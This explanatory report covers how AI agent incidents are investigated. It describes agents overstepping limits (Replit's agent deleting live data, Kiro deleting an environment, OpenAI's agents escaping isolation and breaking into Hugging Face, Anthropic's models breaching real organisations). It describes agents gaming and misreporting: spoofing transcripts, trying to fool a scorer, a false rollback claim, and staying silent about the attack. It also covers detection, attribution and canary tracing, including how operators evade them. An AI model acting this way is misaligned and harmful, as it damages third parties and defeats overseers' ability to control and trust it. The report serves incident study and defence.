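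The agent was right that it had deleted production data, as Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed. Its claim about the rollback was wrong, and The Stack quoted documentation that described rollbacks as covering database changes. The agent's statement about panic is harder to assess, because logs could show whether empty query results came just before the deletion but not that the model "panicked". SaaStr's account still gives panic as the reason for the deletion, so the agent's untested explanation has become part of the incident's history.

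SaaStr described the agent's false claim about the rollback as a lie, but also noted that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so ignorance would be enough to explain the claim. As at PocketOS, the model wrote its account after the event, and the account may not match what led to the command. An angry question may also lead the model to write a more dramatic confession. Lemkin asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale, but the resulting score has no clear meaning.

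An agent's explanation can be useful if investigators treat it as a list of claims to check. In this case, the explanation could have led them to the empty queries and the deletion command. But relying on it was risky, because a customer who believed the claim about the rollback might not have tried to recover the data. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him.

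The set-up also contributed, because Replit used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. Masad responded by separating them automatically. A separate database would have protected the live data whatever the agent's reason for the deletion. NDTV reported that Masad also promised a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened.

### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

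The public has only the parties' accounts of the December 2025 AWS outage, without a record of the agent's session. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, decided to delete the environment. According to GeekWire, the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, who described a 13-hour interruption. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

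Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and called the event extremely limited because it affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. Amazon didn't deny that Kiro was involved. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

Amazon did not say in its explanation whether anyone approved the deletion. It told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. If that setting was still on, an engineer presumably approved the change, and the session should contain the approval. If someone had turned it off, Kiro could have acted alone within the engineer's permissions. The senior employee's description fits the second possibility, but the employee is unnamed and may not have seen the session. Amazon now requires peer review for production access, which would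 make sense in either case.

The two sides also disagreed about a second outage. The Financial Times reported that AI tools had contributed to at least two outages, and Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the disagreement seems to be partly about which business was affected.

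An internal investigation could have settled more of this. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reported that AWS had produced an internal report on the cause but never published it. Even internal documents can change. Fortune (2026) reported that a document about a separate series of incidents at Amazon first named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI wasn't the cause. The removal could have been a correction or an attempt to protect the company's reputation, and the document alone doesn't show which.

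### Experiments in automatic failure attribution

Large companies run too many sessions for people to investigate every failure, so researchers have tested whether a language model can read a failed run and find the step that went wrong. An early benchmark, *Who&When* (2025), contains 184 failed runs. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the runs came from two systems of cooperating agents, both using GPT-4o, and each run has a label for its decisive error.

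The decisive error is the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Step accuracy* is the share of runs in which a method correctly identifies this step. *Agent accuracy* is the share in which it correctly identifies which of the cooperating agents took the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that agent accuracy is the coarser measure, because an agent can act many times in one run.

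The three methods from 2025 are simple. A model reads the whole run and names a step, checks the steps one at a time, or repeatedly halves the run to narrow the search. Deng and colleagues' more elaborate method, DeFA, works in stages:

1. It draws a graph of the run, in which an edge shows that a later step used an instruction or result from an earlier one.
2. It lists steps that may have violated the task's requirements.
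3. It traces where each suspected error came from and whether later steps repeated, worsened or corrected it.
4. A model compares the candidates and asks of each whether correcting it would have turned failure into success.

In one run, agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and the answer given at step 19 was five instead of six. DeFA's graph connected these three steps. The table from step 12 contained the missing film, so the error was in the comparison at step 16, which is also the step labelled as the error in the benchmark.

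Deng and colleagues compared DeFA with the three older methods and four newer ones. They also used *Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark from 2026. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators inserted an error into each successful run and kept only those runs that then failed, so the cause is known. These are the results, in per cent, with the model GLM-5.2:

| Method | *Who&When*: step | *Who&When*: agent | *Pro*: step | *Pro*: agent |
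|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run at once (2025) | 17.9 | 62.5 | 69.7 | 67.4 |
| One step at a time (2025) | 27.2 | 46.7 | 69.0 | 66.3 |
| Repeated halving (2025) | 31.5 | 54.9 | 64.3 | 60.7 |
| Best of the four newer rivals | 43.5 | 63.6 | 72.0 | 77.5 |
| DeFA | 52.7 | 72.3 | 80.3 | 85.4 |

DeFA had the highest step accuracy on both benchmarks with all three models that Deng and colleagues tried. But the benchmark made a bigger difference than the method. Reading the whole run at once found the exact step in 69.7 per cent of the *Pro* runs, well above DeFA's result on the original benchmark. Inserted errors may be easier to find than those that agents make on their own. DeFA's result on the original benchmark is therefore probably the safer guide to ordinary failures, and there it named the wrong step almost half the time. It came within three steps of the labelled error in 71.7 per cent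 of the original runs, which would still save an investigator a lot of reading.

It isn't safe to call these the best results of 2026, because researchers test on different sets of runs. Deng and colleagues used 300 text runs from *Pro*, while *ReCast* used all 6,257. *BLADE* (2026) also withheld the correct answers to the tasks and removed data that showed where errors had been inserted. This is a fairer test for an investigator's purposes, because errors in real sessions aren't marked.

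Reviewers can also disagree about the labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a benchmark that combines several perspectives on which steps led to a failure. This seems more realistic for the ops-bot case, where one reviewer might blame the decision to run the script without reading it and another might blame the failure to ask the developer first.

These experiments provide much less evidence about why an agent misbehaved. On *Pro*, DeFA identified the type of error, such as a hallucination or a wrong tool parameter, in only 41.0 per cent of runs. The benchmark's categories cover mistakes in areas such as reasoning, planning and coordination. They don't correspond to the four causes above, so a high score wouldn't show that a method can detect a stolen account. All the methods also work from the recorded run, which in the invented case contains neither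 the token nor the deletion. The set-up fault in that case isn't a step in the run either.

### What an incident report should include

A standard report could tell companies which evidence to save before it disappears. Ezell and colleagues proposed a framework for analysing incidents in which no attacker compromised the agent. Pustozerova and colleagues extend this work to security incidents, using contributions from 23 experts. They would add records of what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, how tasks and trust passed between people and agents, and which messages agents exchanged.

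Their list also includes the reasoning the model wrote, the source and version of external data, the agent's effects on the operating system, and the identity and authentication tokens it used. In the ops-bot case, these fields would record the note's author, the child process and the shared credential. Recording a token in full would create another leak, so a company should store only a fingerprint or identifier.

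A report would distinguish what the agent could have done from what it did. It would list the tools available to the agent and the tools it used, with the arguments and responses for each call. It would also separate *theoretical autonomy*, the freedom the design allows, from *effective autonomy*, the freedom the agent had during the incident. That distinction would have clarified the Kiro dispute, where Amazon described Kiro's default but not what happened in the session.

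The format is preliminary, and Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which fields should be mandatory. Detailed reports could expose trade secrets or personal data, and an attacker might cause an incident to force a company to disclose this information. They suggest different levels of detail for public reports, technical reproduction and court cases.

According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires certain systems to keep logs for at least six months but doesn't specify which fields to record for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. The six-month minimum may also be too short. If an attacker plants instructions in an agent's memory gradually, the company could delete the earliest evidence before noticing anything wrong.

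## How the agent incidents of 2026 came to light

Most of the documented agent incidents of 2026 happened during AI laboratories' own training runs and tests, not in customers' systems. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do, has recorded 44 incidents in which agents from leading companies escaped from tests, invented results or did things their users hadn't wanted, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

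The best-documented incident is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke in while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. For the test, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' agents run with. As both provider and deployer, it also held records that would normally be split between a provider and a customer. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that when its models ran with the system prompt and agent program of its public products, their tendency to attack infrastructure during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold.

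The case is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often a customer's agent will break into another company, but it is much more useful for understanding detection. The agents shared a credential, staff saw warnings and let the work continue, and two companies investigated the same attack without realising it. All of this could happen to a customer, who would have less evidence without the model's full reasoning.

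### Early signs at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents worked in isolated environments, many of which had no internet access. OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a server that stores software packages, so that they could install software. On 12 May an agent in a training run couldn't find a file it needed and left a note on that server asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and they began using the server to exchange messages. By 26 May, agents were also using it to reach the internet.

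An internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access quite early. OpenAI doesn't say which record the team was looking at, whom it told or what it did next.

On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find services it can reach. Responders traced the sweep to a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit security flaws, and found that the agents were also using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop, perhaps because a port sweep alone is fairly normal in a hacking test. But the responders had already found the message board, which is not normal for agents that should have been isolated from one another.

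The agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the evening before. OpenAI discovered this nine days later, and only because the agents had overloaded the server. Artifactory went down late on 4 July, and an alert followed on 5 July. While restoring the service, responders found an unauthorised user account and plug-ins that could run commands. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by the early hours of 6 July.

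OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the public internet again. OpenAI had blocked the routes agents had used before, and some early attempts to get out through the rebuilt server failed. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although responders had identified it on 27 June. This was arguably OpenAI's worst failure, because OpenAI could have corrected it without a new sensor.

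Stopping the run on 27 June would not have been enough to prevent the intrusion. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from later runs and set up a new message board on 8 July. Some used a research model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was available. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI would have had to work out why its agents were cooperating and check whether its training had encouraged them to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the earlier signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

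### A weekend at Hugging Face

The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems began on Saturday 11 July. One of the company's servers first returned confidential data to an agent at 04:38 UTC that day. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July. The last agent action it recovered was at 14:14 UTC, about two and a half days after the first disclosure.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery of the intrusion to a system in which language models sort through the company's security telemetry. Hugging Face found the intrusion by connecting several signals rather than from any single alert.

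Hugging Face's later technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), seems to have been more critical. According to a summary by the consultancy noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several security tools produced signals during the attack, but Hugging Face gave them too low a priority and didn't connect them while the attack was running. The two accounts are compatible if Hugging Face connected the signals late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

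Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model was involved.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. But Hugging Face's co-founder, Thomas Wolf, and three other people said the companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July, according to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai). Perhaps they didn't count a customer's enquiry as communication about the hack. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the article contained several inaccuracies but didn't identify any when asked.

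On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, this time about unusual identity-related requests connected with Artifactory. The agents had regained administrator access to that server six days earlier. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that they used these credentials to disable anything, but the alert came before they might have been able to do so.

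### How the two investigations met

OpenAI's responders found that the agents had been storing stolen data and attack tools in a third party's account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They preserved the account's files. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials in the files and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because of its own incident, and that its investigation had turned up the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

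The evidence on each side was as follows:

| OpenAI's evidence | Hugging Face's evidence |
|---|---|
| Alerts on a port sweep (27 June), after a server failure (5 July) and on identity-related requests (19 July) | Several signals in security telemetry, which language models helped to connect |
| Agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board | About 17,600 reconstructed actions, in about 6,280 groups |
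| Hugging Face credentials in the files from the Organization 1 account | Two of the same credentials, already replaced |
| Its own Artifactory server, which the agents had used to reach the internet | The hostname of that server |
| The Organization 1 account, which agents had used for storage | The same account |

Some of these matches are stronger evidence than others. A credential can leak to more than one intruder, and the agents had started with Hugging Face credentials that anyone could find on the internet, so OpenAI treated the two credentials as a sign that the companies might be investigating the same incident. The matching hostname and storage account made coincidence much less likely.

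The companies found the match partly by luck. OpenAI wrote to warn Hugging Face about exposed credentials, not to ask whether OpenAI's own agents were the intruders. If the responders had deleted the files in the Organization 1 account before examining them, they might have had no reason to contact Hugging Face that day.

### The 17,600 actions

Hugging Face's count runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation that it rebuilt the actions from logs the agent had left on a code sandbox, an intermediate machine outside OpenAI's network.

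The total counts all the agent activity that Hugging Face could recover, not just attacks on its servers. In noze's daily breakdown, about 4,900 of the actions date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, and nearly 7,700 are from 11 July alone. Most of the actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reported. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical report, added that every destructive request the agent made to the cloud service used a setting that simulates the action without carrying it out. Counting the destructive requests in the logs would therefore have greatly overestimated the damage.

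The logs also contained evidence that an ordinary search couldn't find, because the agents had compressed and scrambled much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple scan recovered only a quarter of the secrets they had taken, and Hugging Face found the rest after reproducing the scrambling key. A company that keeps only the alerts from its logs, and not the raw data, couldn't do this. Hugging Face used language models for the reconstruction, after some trouble finding one that would do it.

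### Where the three accounts differ

OpenAI published its report on 26 August. On the same day, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published theirs, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers had spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

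The clearest disagreement is about the motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark, which was reasonable because the intruders got into five datasets that held such solutions. OpenAI likewise describes its agents as looking for solutions online. But Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the benchmark's answers. The agents expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained those answers, though OpenAI had never switched on such a check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

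On this point, Wijk and colleagues probably have the better evidence. They had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' reasoning, as well as the messages, while Hugging Face had only the traces of actions. Those traces would look the same whether an agent copied a benchmark file to get the answers or to find clues about the scoring. Some doubt remains because the transcripts were so long that the researchers delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

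Hugging Face also couldn't tell how many agents had attacked it. Its first disclosure describes a single system working through many short-lived sandboxes, but Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. The agents constantly discussed the attack with each other and often recognised that it was outside their task. But none of them told a person, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Any plan that relies on agents to report one another would have failed here.

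The companies' timelines also differ. OpenAI dates its agents' first confirmed administrator-level command on the intermediate machine to 11:34 UTC on 9 July, but in noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, such commands begin at 04:01. If both companies mean the same machine, OpenAI's record starts seven and a half hours late, possibly because Hugging Face had the logs from the machine itself. A gap that long would matter to an investigator trying to decide which session had started the attack.

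### Transcripts that the agents had altered

Some agents tampered with the records that investigators later used. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those they examined. The agents had replaced part of the system that carries out tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. In one test, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST".

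OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts. OpenAI may mean that the logs accurately recorded the machine's output, even when that output was false. Wijk and colleagues say that the steps an agent took to set up the deception stayed visible in its transcript. An investigator could therefore learn that something was wrong by reading the whole transcript, but could be mistaken about what had run after looking up only a single command.

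The falsified calls the researchers found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning shows that the calls were meant to deceive the automated scorer, not human investigators. Larger deceptions might have been harder to find. The provider's transcript is usually the best record of what a model requested, but this case is a good reason to check it against host telemetry before using it to establish what the machine did.

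### What the outside review didn't cover

OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood review mostly to 7 to 13 July and excluded its own investigation from the scope. The account of what its staff saw in May and decided on 27 June therefore comes from OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report also omits the prompt the company gave the agents and contains far less raw evidence than Hugging Face's report.

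OpenAI's admissions are credible because they are embarrassing, but it is harder to know what the company left out or hadn't found. In September, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts as early as 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the activity resembled an attempt to map the network for ways in, though they found no sign that it succeeded.

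OpenAI had already disclosed that an agent used someone else's Hugging Face credential that day to look for a file. The researchers said the probing went beyond this. Two outside experts agreed that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and OpenAI notified Hugging Face privately. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching the activity in May could have prevented the July intrusion. That is possible, but OpenAI had other signs by the end of May and didn't draw the right conclusion from them.

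This wasn't the only case that outsiders found first. The Straits Times also mentions activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had made them public. Outsiders can more easily find traces that agents leave on public platforms, which anyone can search, than damage to a private company's database, which leaves no public trace.

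### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

That delay consists of the 44 to 74 days OpenAI took to learn of the access, depending on when in August it did so, and the 10 to 40 days it then took to tell the government. The first period was a failure of detection. How long to wait before telling the government was a matter of judgement, and some of the wait may have been reasonable, since a company has to establish what its agent did before it can give a useful warning. But an early, incomplete warning would have let the people who run the portal start checking their own logs.

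If this had been a customer's agent, a provider with the usual 30-day retention would have deleted its record of the session by about 18 July, before OpenAI knew there was anything to look for. The portal's audit logs might then have been the only detailed record left, and the government had no warning that it needed to preserve them.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated from April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Mythos 5 had also produced a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15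 systems.

At least three months therefore passed between the earliest of these tests and the disclosure. The dates don't show how much of that time Anthropic spent unaware of the problem and how much it spent investigating.

A misconfigured hacking test is especially hard to detect by monitoring the model. The model is supposed to break into something, so a classifier that looks for attacks will flag every session. Apart from the address, the commands can be the same for a practice machine and a real company. To spot the error, the laboratory needs a list of permitted targets and a record of the connections its machines made. A customer who uses an agent for security testing would need the same two things.

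The underlying behaviour is not limited to these two companies. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios. OpenAI says that all current frontier models sometimes cheat to complete a task, and cites work on cheating in evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

### Which monitoring raised the alarm

Every alert known to have started an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, at either company, came from conventional security monitoring, which needed no access to any agent's reasoning. OpenAI's tools reported a port sweep, a failed server and unusual identity requests. Hugging Face's telemetry came from its own infrastructure. This supports the case for monitoring the machines agents work on.

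It doesn't refute the case for monitoring by the provider, because the reasoning monitor that OpenAI says would have caught the early activity wasn't yet running on this kind of work. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and their reasoning and messages were the best evidence of motive once the investigation began. But a provider that monitors only model traffic could have seen the agents' plans without knowing which of the 17,600 actions had worked.

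The evidence on giving agents separate identities is mixed. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same Artifactory credential, which the agents used to run their first message board without exploiting any flaw. Individual credentials would have made it easier to tell which agent had written what. They might also have let responders shut out a few agents without taking the whole server offline. But at both companies, agents later obtained keys that let them issue their own valid credentials. After that, an investigator could find a legitimate-looking account in an audit log and still learn very little about who was using it.

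Narrow permissions would probably have helped more than names. According to noze, the most damaging step at Hugging Face on 11 July depended on one shared account, which an old configuration error had given administrator rights across several internal systems.

### How long each discovery took

Late detection and poor judgement after an alert need different remedies. At Hugging Face, the failure was mainly late detection, because nobody connected the existing signals in time. OpenAI was also slow to detect misbehaviour in July, but it showed poor judgement as well. Although staff had evidence that the agents were cooperating outside their task, OpenAI let a run continue on 27 June and resumed testing on 7 July without having dealt with that behaviour. It has since adopted rules for pausing work after such alerts.

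| Event | Who noticed, and from what | Delay | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents start a message board, 12 May | An internal team at OpenAI; OpenAI doesn't name the record | About 14 days | Probably judgement, since the activity continued |
| OpenAI's agents probe Hugging Face, 13 May | OpenAI disclosed part of it in August; an independent researcher reported more in September | About three months for the first part, four for the rest | Detection |
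| Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory, 26 June | OpenAI's responders, while restoring a failed server | Nine days | Detection, made worse by the decision on 27 June |
| Port-sweep alert, 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | Eight days from the alert until OpenAI took the server offline | Judgement |
| Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems, 11 July | Hugging Face, from security telemetry | About two and a half days until the last recovered action | Detection |
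| The same intrusion, as OpenAI learned of it | OpenAI, from credentials in preserved files and Hugging Face's reply | Nine days | Detection |
| Agents regain administrator access to Artifactory, 13 July | OpenAI, from an alert on identity-related requests | Six days to the alert, then five and a half hours until OpenAI began stopping the runs | Mainly detection |
| Access to the Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI knew in August | 44 to 74 days, then 10 to 40 more until it told the government | Detection, then judgement |
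| Anthropic's misconfigured tests, from April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | At least three months from the earliest tests to disclosure | A faulty set-up; the dates don't separate detection from judgement |

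## Tracing an unknown agent back to its operator

Someone harmed by another party's agent usually has a network address, a record of what the agent did, and perhaps an account name. The address often belongs to a cloud company that rents machines to many customers, and the account may be only a day old, so neither identifies the agent's *operator*, the person or organisation that runs it (usually the deployer). After the July intrusion, even Hugging Face only suspected a leading AI laboratory, according to a post by its chief executive in CX Today's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hacks Hugging Face*.

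Investigators can follow such a trail by asking the cloud company who rented the machine, then checking payment records, and so on. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for individual incidents, but they object that each case needs a separate investigation across several organisations, and agents can cause incidents faster than people can investigate them. They propose using the model provider's logs as a short cut. Others propose that agents identify themselves in advance, so that investigators don't have to search for the operator.

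### The canary protocol, step by step

An agent can respond to a message only after its model has processed some version of it. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider logs that text alongside an account. A victim who controls some of what the agent reads can therefore add a distinctive signal, called a *canary*, for the provider to look for.

Suppose an online shop is receiving hundreds of abusive refund demands from an agent it can't identify. The shop asks its messaging platform for help, and the platform's abuse team serves as the *authority*, the trusted party that sends requests to model providers. The police or an infrastructure company could also act as the authority.

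1. The abuse team adds an invented reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19, to the shop's next reply.
2. The team records when the agent read the reply. If the reply went out at 14:05:10 and the agent answered at 14:05:30, the team might choose a window from 14:04 to 14:07 to allow for delays and inaccurate clocks.
3. The team sends the code and the window to every participating provider, because it doesn't know which one the agent uses. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window.
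4. Each provider ranks any matching sessions for review. It can then warn the account holder, suspend the account, or pass the candidates to the authority for investigation or legal process.

An agent that doesn't accept messages is harder to reach. The authority has to predict where the agent will go next, such as the next name in a staff directory it has been working through, and leave a canary there that triggers an alert when read. If the prediction is wrong, the authority finds nothing, but it doesn't accuse anyone either.

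It may also be possible to trace an agent that has already stopped. Chocron and colleagues' definition of an *exact-string canary* includes any long text that the agent read and that is unique within the window. A service that puts a unique number in every reply has in effect placed canaries in advance. It could ask the model provider about an attack from last week, if the provider still has the logs.

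The position of a tracking identifier on a web page affects whether it reaches the agent's model. In one experiment, a filter tried to remove identifiers before the model read the page. Unique strings in file names still reached the model 90 per cent of the time and visible record numbers 87 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for strings in hidden metadata tags.

Matching exact strings works very well when the operator isn't hiding. Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they had planted in conversations, and a long random string will practically never appear in an unrelated session by chance. But a match shows only that the session contained the text. If a shop employee pasted the correspondence into a chatbot to ask for advice, that session would match too.

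### Canaries of meaning

An operator who wants to hide can have another program rewrite everything before the model reads it, which destroys an exact string. Ordinary processing can do the same, for instance when a voice agent's speech recognition mishears a code. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use *semantic canaries*, which are properties such as tone, topic or page layout that should survive a change of wording. The provider detects them with a trained classifier.

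Many sessions include an angry customer, so a single property identifies nobody. The authority instead starts from a list of *n* candidate properties and secretly draws a set *K* of them at random. The number it draws and places is *k*. If *P* is the set of properties that the classifier finds in a session, the session matches when

*|K ∩ P| ≥ m*

where *m* is the number of matches required. With *n* = 30, *k* = 5 and *m* = 3, there are 142,506 possible draws, and a session matches if it has at least three of the five properties drawn.

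The protocol's security depends on keeping the draw secret. Chocron and colleagues assume that a hostile operator knows the list, *k* and *m*, but not *K*. To be sure of avoiding a match, the operator would have to suppress *n* − *m* + 1 properties, or 28 of the 30 in this example. It could also discard every message that has at least *m* properties from the full list, but it would lose many ordinary messages.

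Chocron and colleagues also want each property to matter enough to the agent's task that removing it makes the agent perform worse. This is hard to achieve. The messaging canaries were writing patterns, and a scammer's agent could presumably do without many of them. The web canaries included reading like a local business, a forum or a gambling site, and a victim would have to work several of these into one page without making it look odd. In the cyber experiment, the model that rewrote the pages had instructions to keep the patterns prominent, even though the signal is supposed to look ordinary.

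### Results in messaging, web and cyber tests

For messaging, Chocron and colleagues generated 200,000 twelve-turn conversations with a small language model. They then rewrote one of the user's turns for each property they planted. For the web, they planted canaries in 10,000 real pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of websites. For cyber, an agent read pages containing the canaries while it tried to break into 15 practice websites and find a hidden code.

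With *k* = 5, the provider's search required three matches in messaging and four in web and cyber. It recovered 96.4 per cent of marked sessions in messaging, 96.9 per cent in web and 96.4 per cent in cyber. The false-match rate, the share of unmarked sessions that also matched, was 1.5 per cent in messaging, 10.6 per cent in web and 3.6 per cent in cyber.

The messaging and web rates come from about 180,000 unmarked conversations and 200,000 unmarked pages. The cyber rates come from much less data. The false-match rate is based on 150 unmarked sessions, and the recovery rate probably on only 28 marked ones, in which case 96.4 per cent means 27 of 28. Chocron and colleagues also say they chose the classifier's sensitivity for this setting after seeing how different choices performed.

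The marked web pages and cyber sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, and the researchers didn't run controls of matching length. Some of the recovery may therefore be due to the extra text rather than the canaries. The web test also treats a single page as a session. A real agent may read dozens of pages in one session, which would give the classifier many more chances to find the required properties by accident.

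When the operator simply rephrased all incoming text, recovery hardly changed for web pages, fell slightly in cyber and fell by about 13 percentage points in messaging. An operator who knew the list of properties and rewrote each one it found reduced recovery much more, to about 70 per cent in cyber and about 20 per cent in messaging, although web recovery was still above 90 per cent.

It is less clear whether such rewriting makes the agent much less useful to its operator. In a messaging test with nine properties, rewriting doubled the length of the messages and lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them, which would be a problem for a scammer. In cyber tests, the agent solved far fewer challenges after targeted rewriting with six or seven properties. But with five, the setting used for the main results, it solved 25.0 per cent with rewriting and 21.4 per cent without it.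 That comparison involves only 28 sessions, so it doesn't show that rewriting leaves performance intact, but it also doesn't support the claim that evasion greatly reduces performance.

In messaging with *k* = 9 and *m* = 6, an operator that discarded suspicious input by rejecting every conversation with six or more listed properties would have lost 84 per cent of ordinary conversations. A scam agent that did this would be of little use to a scammer because it would ignore most of its victims.

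### Ten thousand sessions in the window

A recovery rate above 96 per cent is not enough to identify a session, because the provider is looking for one session among many. If *N* sessions were active in the window and the false-match rate is *f*, the search will return about *N × f* false matches. With 10,000 sessions, the 1.5 per cent false-match rate for messaging produces about 150.

| Setting | *k* placed | *m* required | Recovery | False-match rate | Innocent matches among 10,000 sessions |
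|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging | 5 | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | about 150 |
| Messaging | 9 | 6 | 79.0% | 0.20% | about 20 |
| Web | 5 | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% | about 1,060 |
| Web | 5 | 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% | about 200 |
| Web | 7 | 6 | 76.7% | 0.23% | about 23 |
| Cyber | 5 | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% | about 360 |
| Cyber | 7 | 7 | 96.9% | 1.80% | about 180 |

The chance that a randomly chosen match is the right one is roughly *r* / (*r* + *N × f*), where *r* is the recovery rate. For messaging with five canaries, this is 0.964 / (0.964 + 150), or about 0.6 per cent. With nine canaries and six required matches, the chance rises to about 4 per cent, but the search then misses the right session about one time in five.

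Reviewers would start with the sessions that contain the most canaries, and a session full of refund demands to one shop should be easy to recognise. The list is therefore useful for an investigation, but suspending every account on it would be indefensible. A provider's staff may also read many innocent customers' sessions to find one agent.

A second round might help more than a stricter threshold. The abuse team could plant a new draw an hour later and keep only the accounts that match both times. If the two results were independent, about two innocent candidates would remain (10,000 × 0.015²), and recovery would fall only to about 93 per cent. The results probably wouldn't be fully independent, because a customer with long and varied conversations is likely to match more than one draw. A second round also works only if the agent is still active.

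The number of false matches grows with the number of providers and the size of each. At a provider with a million sessions in the window, even a false-match rate of 0.20 per cent produces 2,000 false matches. If the agent uses only one provider, every match at the others is false. An authority would benefit from planting an exact string alongside the canaries that are matched by meaning, because a careless operator will not filter the string out, and searching for it may then return a single session.

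### IDs that agents show to strangers

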